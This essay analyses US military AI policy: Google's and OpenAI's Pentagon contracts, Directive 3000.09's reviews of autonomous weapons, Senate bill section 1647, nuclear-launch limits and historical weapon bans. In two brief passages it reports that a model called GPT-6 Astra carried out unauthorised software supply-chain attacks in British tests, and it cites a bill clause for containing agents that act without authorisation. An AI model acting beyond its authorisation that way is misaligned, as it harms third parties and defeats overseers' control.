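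None of these reasons addresses the objection behind the pledge. Hassabis and Manyika did not argue that AI weapons had become reliable or that building them had become less wrong. The pledge's wording was not out of date, since it described weapons by their purpose and so covered language models, which hardly existed in 2018. Political and market changes ended the pledge, and similar changes could have ended a pledge on another use even as the technical risk of that use grew.

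Google's pledge lasted six years and eight months. Five months after dropping it, Google signed a prototype contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses until early 2024 and took a similar contract the following year. Two companies are too few to establish how long such promises usually last, and Anthropic kept its two limits at great expense. But Google and OpenAI could each drop their promise without asking anyone, and both did so before signing a large military contract. While in force, Google's pledge kept the company out of Maven, but Palantir took over much of the work and the programme grew.

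Employees had helped bring about the pledge, but by 2026 they had less influence. Close to 600 signed an open letter against the classified deal, and current and former staff told Fortune (2026) that threats to resign no longer swayed the company. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned in June, says that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign. He also recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis maintained the company's AI principles "haven't changed". Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports two more resignations in October.

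### The agreement of April 2026

Google has not published its terms, so outsiders know them mainly through a report by The Information. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) summarizes that report, which says the Pentagon may use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". According to Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon*, the contract also gives Google no veto over how the government uses the models and requires the company to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

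| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | Excluded where law or policy requires human control | Excluded without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance, including with purchased data | No mass surveillance, perhaps only if human oversight is lacking |
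| Safety filters | OpenAI controls them | Google adjusts them at the government's request |
| Where the wording comes from | Extracts that OpenAI published | Press reports |

The table has a "perhaps" because the phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If so, the department could carry out mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it. Google's wording on weapons is broader than Anthropic's limits were. According to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, it includes target selection, which would cover systems such as Maven that propose targets to people. Much depends on what counts as appropriate oversight, which the Pentagon will decide.

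The most important difference between the two agreements is over filters. OpenAI's contract language may be weak, but the company says it can still block a request, while Google apparently cannot keep a filter that the government wants it to loosen. Turner wrote that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", in a comment reported by Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

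Neither company appears to have changed its limits publicly since April. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Built In describes the language in xAI's deal as similar to Google's, but xAI, Microsoft and Amazon do not seem to have published their terms. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". That is a rival's guess, but any limit set by a single supplier has a weakness, because an official whose request OpenAI's filter blocks may be able to take it to another company's model. OpenAI did ask the government to offer its terms to every AI company, but those terms would not oblige any of them to keep the same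 filters.

### Who should write the rules

Altman defended the deal by arguing that a supplier should not run a war. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he told employees. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical advice but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. Mulligan likewise said the department objected to companies governing operations through usage policies. Commanders have intelligence that a software company lacks, and they answer to an elected government.

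Under Altman's distinction, a warning that a model is too unreliable to choose targets is technical advice, which a company could give while still leaving the decision to the government, but refusing to help watch a whole population is a moral judgement. Yet OpenAI's contract is firmer on surveillance, where it names the use and the data, than on weapons, where the limit depends on the department's policy.

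The Intercept found that all four of the 2025 contracts, including Anthropic's, also required the companies to take part in "risk forecasting" exercises so that new models would not take the Pentagon by surprise. Michael's department evidently thought that some risks of the next models were foreseeable, even if he is right that nobody can list 20 years of uses. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it forecasts the dangers of its own product, and she would rely on independent assessors instead.

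Tillipman's main criticism is that procurement was not designed to settle questions like these. A contract binds only the parties that sign it. The public can't debate terms it can't read, and the parties can later negotiate those terms away without a vote. She points out that OpenAI rewrote a surveillance term in response to public backlash, without formal legal review, and that Altman announced the change on social media.

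Defenders of contracts can argue that OpenAI fixed a bad clause in three days, which Congress could not have done. But the two parties could weaken the clause just as quickly, perhaps in a classified annex. Contracts work well for details that change with each model, such as how often to update a filter, but poorly for limits meant to outlast the people who negotiated them.

The government is also using its buying power to prevent suppliers from setting limits. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies. If the agency adopts it, companies will have even less room to set such limits. OpenAI says the democratic process should answer the most consequential questions, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads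 OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. In late November, the outlet was still asking which uses OpenAI meant.

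## Directive 3000.09 and review by senior officials

OpenAI's contractual limit on autonomous weapons depends largely on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. During the quarrel with Anthropic, Emil Michael told reporters in February, "We want guardrails," and, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* (2026), he also pointed to "lots of regulations" that already cover autonomous weapons.

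The directive sets a general standard rather than banning any kind of weapon by name. It requires senior officials to approve any autonomous weapon outside a few defensive and non-lethal categories, once before full development and again before troops receive it.

### The standard of human judgement

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the directive, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. A commander may exercise this judgement by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

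The wording is vague so that the level of human control can vary with the situation. A rule that a human must approve every shot would stop a ship from defending itself against a salvo of missiles. A weapon sent into a town needs far closer control than one used at sea. But two officials can read the same phrase and approve very different weapons, and an outsider would struggle to show that either had broken the rule.

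Other requirements are more concrete. The weapon must work against an enemy who adapts to it. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch it off. Designers must also use, where appropriate, technologies that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". A frontier model would have trouble meeting that requirement if it is a black box, as the government described it in court.

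The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Accepting some failures is sensible, because no usable weapon is free of them, but the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

### Which systems need senior approval

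The directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, and it calls partly autonomous ones semi-autonomous.

| System | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a tank an operator has picked | No senior approval |
| A supervised laser that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No senior approval |
| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed ship from incoming missiles | No senior approval |
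| An autonomous jammer that disables equipment without lethal force | No senior approval |
| A swarm that finds and attacks any tank in an area | Senior approval, twice |
| A supervised weapon that picks people as targets | Senior approval, twice |
| Autonomous software that attacks computer networks | Outside the directive |
| Software that proposes targets to an analyst | Outside the directive, unless it is part of a weapon |

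The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those that target equipment, not people. The laser in Michael's example, which protects sleeping soldiers, would need no senior approval if someone supervised it. His missile defence example is less clear, because the exemption covers bases and crewed platforms but does not mention cities. Even so, the Pentagon wrote a workable exception for machines that defend people against other machines, which is roughly what Anthropic says it offered in its contract.

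The directive has excluded cyber systems since 2012. Michael Horowitz, then head of the policy office responsible for the directive, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies governed such systems and the department saw no need to add them. The exclusion matters more now that GPT-6 Astra has carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in British tests. The directive would not require senior approval for a military system built on such a model, however autonomous the system was.

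### A drone swarm under review

Suppose a company offers the Marine Corps a swarm of 100 drones that searches a stretch of coast for enemy armour, divides the targets among the drones and attacks without further human approval. The programme office first has to classify the swarm. If an operator selects a particular formation of tanks and the drones only divide those tanks among themselves, the swarm is semi-autonomous. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because under the directive choosing a type of target does not count as selecting a target. A swarm that can work either way also counts as autonomous. No exemption applies here, because the swarm seeks out tanks to attack rather than defending a base or a ship.

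Before formal development begins, three officials must approve the design: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A working group from the department's policy, legal, testing and AI offices supports them. The officials check that the planned way of using the swarm leaves room for human judgement, that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that its design limits the damage from a failure or a hacker. They also need plans for realistic tests and for following the department's AI ethics principles, as well as a preliminary legal review.

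Much depends on how long a swarm may search for targets and over how large an area. A commander who releases it for 20 minutes over a beach that civilians have left has made most of the important judgements himself. If he releases it for two days over a coastal road, the traffic will change after he gives the order, and the software will have to assess situations he could not foresee. The directive sets no numerical limit on time or distance, so the three officials have to decide how much of each to allow.

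Testers then try the swarm in realistic conditions, against opponents who might use decoys or jam its signals. The directive requires them to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". A hundred drones that each follow sensible rules can still fail as a group, for example by all chasing the same decoy. The testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the swarm quickly.

The swarm needs a second approval before the Marines can use it. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering in this review, and the officials now look for test results instead of plans. Lawyers must have finished their review, which is the American counterpart of an Article 36 review. The Marines must also have trained the operators and set up monitoring to detect changes in surroundings, data or use that could make the swarm fail.

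The directive requires a new review if the swarm's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Using the swarm against trucks in a city would clearly require one. It is harder to judge whether a software update would, because the directive does not define "substantially", although engineers must test every change to make sure that critical safety features still work. A frontier model that its maker often replaced would therefore cause the same difficulty here as in an Article 36 review.

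In cases of urgent military need, any of the four senior officials can ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the review. The two approvals are then no longer required, but the directive's other requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement still apply. The waiver has no time limit, and the directive does not require anyone to tell Congress about it.

This procedure answers Michael's argument about 20 years of unforeseeable uses better than any list of permitted uses could. Nobody had to foresee the swarm in 2012, because officials judge it on evidence about that particular swarm. If tests go badly, they can restrict it or send it back to the engineers without banning every other autonomous weapon. The review does much less to address an intrinsic objection. None of its checks covers whether a machine should choose whom to kill, so a swarm that hunted soldiers accurately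 and lawfully could pass them all.

It is also hard to know how strictly officials apply the procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, which the directive had created seven years earlier. In January 2023, a reporter's question about whether any weapon had gone through the review led a Pentagon official to decline to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps few weapons needed approval, or perhaps the department reviewed some in secret. Either way, the public has no record of refusals from which to judge whether officials are willing to reject a weapon.

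### How easily the department can change the rule

The department can change the directive without waiting for Congress, but for years it was slow to do so. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Paul Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, called the 2023 revision the first major update since 2012. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24 and added the AI ethics principles, a flow chart and the working group, but imposed no major new limits on development. Supporters welcomed a clear procedure in place of a vague one. Human Rights Watch called the revision an inadequate response to the dangers.

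President Trump has ordered more frequent reviews of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, gave Hegseth 90 days to update it and requires a review every year after that because AI is changing so quickly. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether Hegseth has issued a new text. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, thought the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

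An annual review would provide a fixed occasion to ask whether the technology has changed, which Anthropic's limits apparently lacked. But the department would be reviewing its own rule, and the president set no test for deciding when to loosen or tighten it. His memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to deployment and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A supervised weapon could meet that definition even if nobody approved its targets.

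The memorandum is stricter about waivers for suppliers than the directive is about waivers for weapons. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the new policy. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Hegseth could add the same time limit and reporting requirement to the directive's waiver without slowing the response to a real emergency.

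The Pentagon's doctrine for choosing targets, revised in April, already anticipates more autonomy. Bloomberg obtained the revision and described it in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine expects a move towards systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and says future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement and the doctrine can both be true, since the official described current practice and the doctrine concerns the future. The public cannot compare them in detail because the latest public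 edition of the doctrine dates from 2018.

Hegseth has also shortened some reviews. His memorandum of 28 September on defences against drones gives lawyers 10 days to review a weapon once they have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. One service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials must grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

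These changes are easy to defend for counter-drone weapons because delay leaves troops exposed, the intended target is a machine, and repeating another service's tests may add little. The same incentives would be more dangerous in a review of the swarm, where an official who doubts the evidence should find it as easy to refuse approval as to grant it. The memorandum doesn't apply to offensive swarms, but Hegseth's January strategy applied a similar preference for speed to military AI in general.

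### Staff, testing and the GAO study

The directive relies heavily on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office assesses weapons independently of the services that buy them. The office sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the weapons it oversees meet those standards. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its earlier size. He wrote in a memorandum that an internal review had found redundant work that no statute required and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. That spring it also moved to close offices it had set up to reduce civilian harm.

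Cutting duplicated work need not make weapons less safe, but autonomous weapons will probably need more independent testing, because their software changes often and can fail in ways that a standard range test does not reveal. The department is meanwhile building up the organisations that will buy and use them. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment of such systems. Officers whose job is to get weapons into use have less reason than independent testers to fail them in tests.

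The two officials leading the effort, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised in a letter of 19 October that "evidence will decide outcomes". MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that they count combat performance as evidence, alongside competitions and exercises. Combat is the most realistic test and can expose faults that no exercise would, but some of those faults will be discovered only when people are hit. The directive requires realistic testing before a weapon enters service, so the new command can use combat results to decide which approved systems to expand, but not to replace that testing.

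The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a study of the department's AI projects on 14 October. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, reports that the auditors surveyed ten officials about ten projects, with uses such as identifying targets, processing surveillance and helping with tactical decisions. They compared the projects with six tenets of responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memorandum, which cover matters such as oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their project in operations, four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after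 deployment.

A sample of ten projects out of more than 300 is too small to establish how common these problems are. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, four misaligned projects would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent. Some of the projects were at an early stage, when requirements may still change. An official who has identified a risk may be doing the job well. The other four officials may have had safer projects or may not have looked as hard.

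The study's sample is small, but it is enough to show that such gaps exist in real projects. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying for the directive, because an autonomous weapon cannot properly pass its second review without a monitoring regime. However, the six tenets are guidance, not binding rules, and not all of the ten projects were weapons, so the study did not test whether the senior officials enforce the directive.

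The department authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023, but had filled only three by February 2026. The division helps to teach project teams about the guidelines, and officials told GAO that better access to its expertise would help them apply the tenets. With three people for more than 300 projects, most teams can expect little help from the division. GAO found that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the empty posts. It recommended that the department address the shortage and define the responsibilities and meeting schedules of the office that oversees AI rules. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

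## Limits set by Congress on nuclear launch and autonomous weapons

Congress can order the Pentagon to make changes that GAO can only recommend, and officials cannot cancel those orders with a memorandum. So far Congress has used this power cautiously on military AI. It has declared that AI should not weaken human control of nuclear weapons, and in early December 2026 it was still negotiating a bill that would regulate autonomous weapons.

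### Human control of nuclear launch

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" that decision. On 16 November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law the following month, makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

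In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would turn this policy into a prohibition. The bill would forbid using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

| | Step that needs a human | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Informing and executing the decision | Policy that a later president can replace |
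| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | The decision | Political statement, with no means of checking |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Executing the decision | Statute, but it only declares a policy |
| Senate committee bill, 2026 | The decision | Would bind the defence secretary if enacted |

Section 1638 is law, but it carries no penalty, withholds no money and makes no official responsible for compliance. An administration that automated part of the launch process would contradict the declared policy, but a court would probably find no command in the section to enforce.

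The wording also matters because a machine can influence a decision without making it. If software recommends a strike and the president has four minutes to approve it, a human has made the decision and both leaders have kept their word. Of the four texts, only the 2022 review covers the information the president relies on.

### The argument for an automated response

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued for more automation in their essay *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. During the Cold War, a president could expect up to half an hour between the first warning of a Soviet missile attack and the explosions. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could cut that to a few minutes. In that time officers must detect the attack, confirm it, brief the president and transmit an order. An enemy might hope to kill the president and destroy the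 command system before they can finish.

Lowther and McGiffin considered other remedies, such as a policy of striking first. They concluded that the United States might need an AI system, with responses chosen in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" fast enough to keep up. Their title refers to Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership, though most accounts of Perimeter describe duty officers taking the last step. The proposal makes most sense as a deterrent, because an enemy has less reason to try to kill the president if it knows that doing so will not prevent retaliation. The president would still make the decision, but before the attack.

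Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea within weeks. He wanted AI almost everywhere else in the department, but said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause.

False alarms are the main reason to require a human decision before a nuclear launch. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system signalled five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust. A response chosen in advance would have depended on the warning alone. Engineers also couldn't use real examples to train a system to recognise a nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one.

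The United States also keeps missile submarines at sea, where an enemy would struggle to find them all. A president can therefore wait until the warning proves true and still retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin have a stronger argument about the communications that would carry the order, which an attack might destroy. But the government can build more links and protect them better without letting a machine decide whether to launch.

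If an automated nuclear launch system had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of responding to a false alarm, the chance of at least one accidental nuclear war over 50 years would be about 5 percent. If an accidental war and a deliberate one were equally bad, the system would be worth having only if it prevented more than one deliberate attack per 1,000 years. Nobody can measure how often it would respond to a false alarm or how many attacks it would prevent. Emil Michael's argument for automated missile defence also starts from a very short deadline, but a false alarm there would waste one interceptor rather than start a nuclear war.

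### Why governments accepted this limit

A mistaken nuclear launch is about as irreversible as an act can be, and the limit covers a single decision that a drafter can name in a few words. It does not stop the armed forces from using AI in early warning, where software that tells real launches from false alarms could give the president more time. That would ease the problem Lowther and McGiffin described without automating the response.

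The 20-year argument is also weak here. The objection to automated launch rests partly on the risk that an unreliable system would start a war by accident. Better technology might remove that risk in theory, but no test could show that a system would make such a mistake less than once in 1,000 years. The objection will therefore last about as long as one that applies however good the technology is.

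Biden and Xi gave up very little by agreeing to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, because neither had announced plans to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that governments would accept a limit on weapons they want and are already building.

### The Senate committee's rules for autonomous weapons

The nuclear prohibition is one clause of section 1647 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). The section would also make it the department's policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI to the extent practicable, with appropriate human oversight, and would write much of Directive 3000.09 into permanent law, including its two reviews of each weapon.

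In some ways the committee went further than the directive. Its rules cover AI that helps to confirm a target or decide whether to attack it, so they should apply to software such as the Maven Smart System. The directive covers such software only when it is part of a weapon. However, the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", which may exclude this software after all. The department would also have to keep records of how a system selected its targets. Operators could report doubts about a system without fear of reprisal, and would have to stay proficient at identifying targets by hand.

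The bill handles changing technology better than most guardrails do. Each approval would last three years, after which the system would need another review. Like aviation authorities, the department would collect reports of failures and near misses, including cases where a system chose a wrong target but did not fire. A separate section gives the department until 15 December 2027 to issue binding security standards for AI agents, including procedures for containing one that acts without authorisation. GPT-6 Astra's attacks in the British tests show why such procedures are needed.

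The reviews would be weaker. The directive requires three senior officials to approve a weapon at each stage. Under the bill, Emil Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, could approve it alone after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or the secretary could designate somebody else to do so. The directive's extra approvals would remain only as department policy, which Hegseth can change. Close variants of an approved system would count as approved, which is lenient for software whose behaviour can change between versions. The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure every covered system works in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the department's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

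The bill makes the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", only slightly clearer. The committee divides it into two levels according to how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed, but does not specify how much judgement a person must exercise at either level.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, added an amendment on "ultimate human responsibility" to the defense bill. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that it would stop the Pentagon from removing people from the chain of decisions that leads to a killing. The text is less strict, because it requires that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon only "when appropriate given system design". If engineers build a drone that cannot receive radio signals because an enemy would jam them, the department could argue that a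 way to stop it was not appropriate to the design. Kelly voted against the whole bill, citing its cost and the president's defiance of Congress over the war with Iran.

The Senate's definition of an autonomous weapon leaves another gap. It excludes a weapon that merely uses terminal guidance, the steering in the last part of a flight, to "acquire and track a target class designated by a human operator". Under the directive, a swarm told to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous and needs senior approval. A manufacturer could argue that the Senate's definition exempts such a swarm from review. This argument would be weak for drones that search a coast for two days, but stronger for drones that search a beach in their final minute of flight.

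### Two weaker prohibitions and a wartime clause

Section 1647 lists two more forbidden uses, both close to the limits Anthropic had wanted. Neither is as firm as the nuclear one.

The department could not let an autonomous weapon use lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Because that phrase has no fixed meaning, the prohibition permits whatever the reviewers consider appropriate. The department also could not use AI to monitor or profile people in the United States in ways the Constitution does not permit, "regardless of the origin of the data used". The phrase about the data's origin seems to cover records bought from data brokers, but the clause allows activities "conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". Amodei's complaint was that buying such records is lawful, so the prohibition would mostly forbid what is already illegal.

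A later clause limits the section's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. Read literally, it would exclude ordinary surveillance software. A judge might resist that reading because it would leave the surveillance clause with almost no effect. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

The bill does settle Michael's missile scenario. It exempts supervised weapons from the reviews if they shoot at equipment to stop urgent or massed attacks. Unlike the directive, it does not limit the exemption to the defense of bases and crewed platforms, so an interceptor protecting a city would qualify if an operator supervised it. Exempted weapons would still be subject to the three prohibitions.

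The section has no formal waiver, but a clause near the end provides that nothing in the section prevents the rapid development and deployment of military AI in a national security crisis, a conflict or a war. No official has to declare that the condition applies, whereas the directive's waiver requires a decision by the deputy secretary. Nobody has to notify Congress either, although another section of the bill requires the department to do so within 30 days if it changes its plans for which models to offer on GenAI.mil. Because the United States went to war with Iran in 2026, a department that disliked the reviews might have been able to invoke the clause from the first day. The clause would be harder to use against the nuclear prohibition, which forbids a use of AI rather than its development or deployment.

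The committee also described the section as "temporary in nature until the governed technologies mature". It set no date, no test of maturity and no official to judge it, so the rules would stay in force until Congress repealed them. A sunset clause would end them on a set date unless Congress renewed them. The department would have to report on the section every year until 2037, which would give Congress a regular chance to reconsider it. Maturity is a sensible condition for the rules on testing, where the objection depends on the current state of the technology, but it makes little sense for the surveillance clause, where the risk grows as systems improve.

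### Stricter bills

The Senate text largely follows a bill that Jack Reed, the committee's senior Democrat, and Senator Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. The committee's Republican majority accepted it. The committee also took large parts of Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced on 4 June.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* proposed design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from both nuclear targeting and nuclear launch, but the committee left out targeting. Senator Elissa Slotkin also proposed a bill on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

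Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a limit that an outsider could check. Its "five-second rule", reported by Axios, would guarantee a human operator a few seconds to consider the machine's recommendation. Operators could easily wait five seconds before most strikes. But in a massed attack by 100 drones, one operator would need more than eight minutes to spend five seconds on each, so the rule would need an exception for defence. The rule also would not guarantee careful judgment, since an operator could still approve a bad target in five seconds.

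### The bill after the November elections

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) describes the House's approach as friendlier to industry and the Senate's as sometimes more rigid. House negotiators may therefore try to loosen the Senate's AI rules, though the law firm does not list those rules among the differences it highlights.

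The full Senate has never debated its version of the defence bill. A motion to begin debate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Democrats blocked it in protest over the war with Iran. After the elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) named total spending as the hardest dispute, followed by the response to renewed military action against Iran. Senator Tim Kaine told Defense Daily in mid-November that he expected Congress to settle the defence bill and the Pentagon's funding together. Temporary funding runs out on 11 December. Around the start of December, six House Democrats were still asking colleagues to remove a provision on cooperation with Israel (JNS, *Anti-Israel House Dems call for removal of US-Israel cooperation*).

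If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the new Democratic majorities start again. Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than six decades, so it will probably pass one eventually, but it may change the AI rules first. Reed, who helped write those rules, is in line to chair the Senate committee, where he would no longer need Republican votes to make them stricter.

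He would need some Republican votes on the Senate floor. By Greenberg Traurig's count in mid-November, Democrats and their allies had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats. Ending a Senate debate takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Trump's order to remove barriers to military AI suggests that he would dislike stricter rules. But a defence bill is hard to veto because it also authorises military programmes that both parties want. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence act for fiscal 2021.

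### A statute compared with a contract

A statute would bind the department whichever supplier's model it used, unlike the limits in OpenAI's and Google's contracts. A company would not have to risk being designated a supply chain risk to defend the limit, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.

Voters can also read a bill and see how their representatives voted on it, whereas the government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's amendment before releasing it. This helps less with section 1647, which is one of several hundred sections in a bill that senators have so far fought over for other reasons. But a reader can still find the wartime clause and object to it before it becomes law, which nobody outside the talks could do with OpenAI's ban on "unconstrained monitoring".

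Enforcing such limits is harder. A War on the Rocks commentary, written shortly before the elections, notes that the administration has disputed Congress's authority to impose some requirements in the previous defence act and has refused to follow others. It argues that Congress must use its control of spending, its oversight powers and, as a last resort, impeachment to make the executive comply. Courts can sometimes help, as when Judge Lin set aside one designation of Anthropic partly because Hegseth had ignored steps required by statute. But Anthropic had lost business and could sue, which would be much harder for a foreign civilian wrongly targeted by an autonomous weapon. Unlike a supplier's filter, a statute also cannot stop a prohibited request when an officer types it.

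The defence bill comes up every year, so Congress can revise its rules about as often as the technology changes. The act for fiscal 2026 already created a steering committee of senior officials to write policy on advanced AI, according to LawAI, and the next bill addresses weapons. Section 1647 of that bill would be permanent law, staying in force without further action by Congress. Another provision would bar the department from spending fiscal 2027 money to reduce the number of intercontinental missiles, a limit that Congress would have to renew each year.

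A yearly funding ban on fully autonomous weapons would suit Amodei's objection, which depends on the weapons being too unreliable, because the ban's supporters would have to show every year that this was still true. But Congress can fail to pass a bill in time for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in 2026, and the ban could then lapse. A permanent ban with a mandatory vote every few years would avoid that risk. The weapons' supporters, rather than their opponents, would also have to win the vote to change the rule.

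## Bans on balloon bombing, gas shells and blinding lasers

Governments were already choosing between permanent and renewable bans in 1899. At a peace conference in The Hague, they banned bombing from balloons for five years and gas shells indefinitely, although neither weapon was yet in general use. Russia had called the conference to stop armaments from growing, a more modest aim than the disarmament many people expected, according to Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*. The balloon ban lapsed, and the gas ban collapsed in 1915. In 1995 governments meeting in Vienna banned lasers designed to blind people, again before any army had used one in war, and that ban appears to have held.

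### Captain Crozier's five-year limit

Balloon bombing had a poor record by 1899. In 1849, Austrian troops besieging Venice released paper balloons carrying explosives, and some drifted back and blew up over the Austrians. Ted Richard, a US Air Force lawyer, describes the episode in the Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026). Most delegates at The Hague in 1899 saw little military use in the weapon and were at first ready to ban it permanently. Captain William Crozier, a US Army delegate, asked them to limit the ban to five years.

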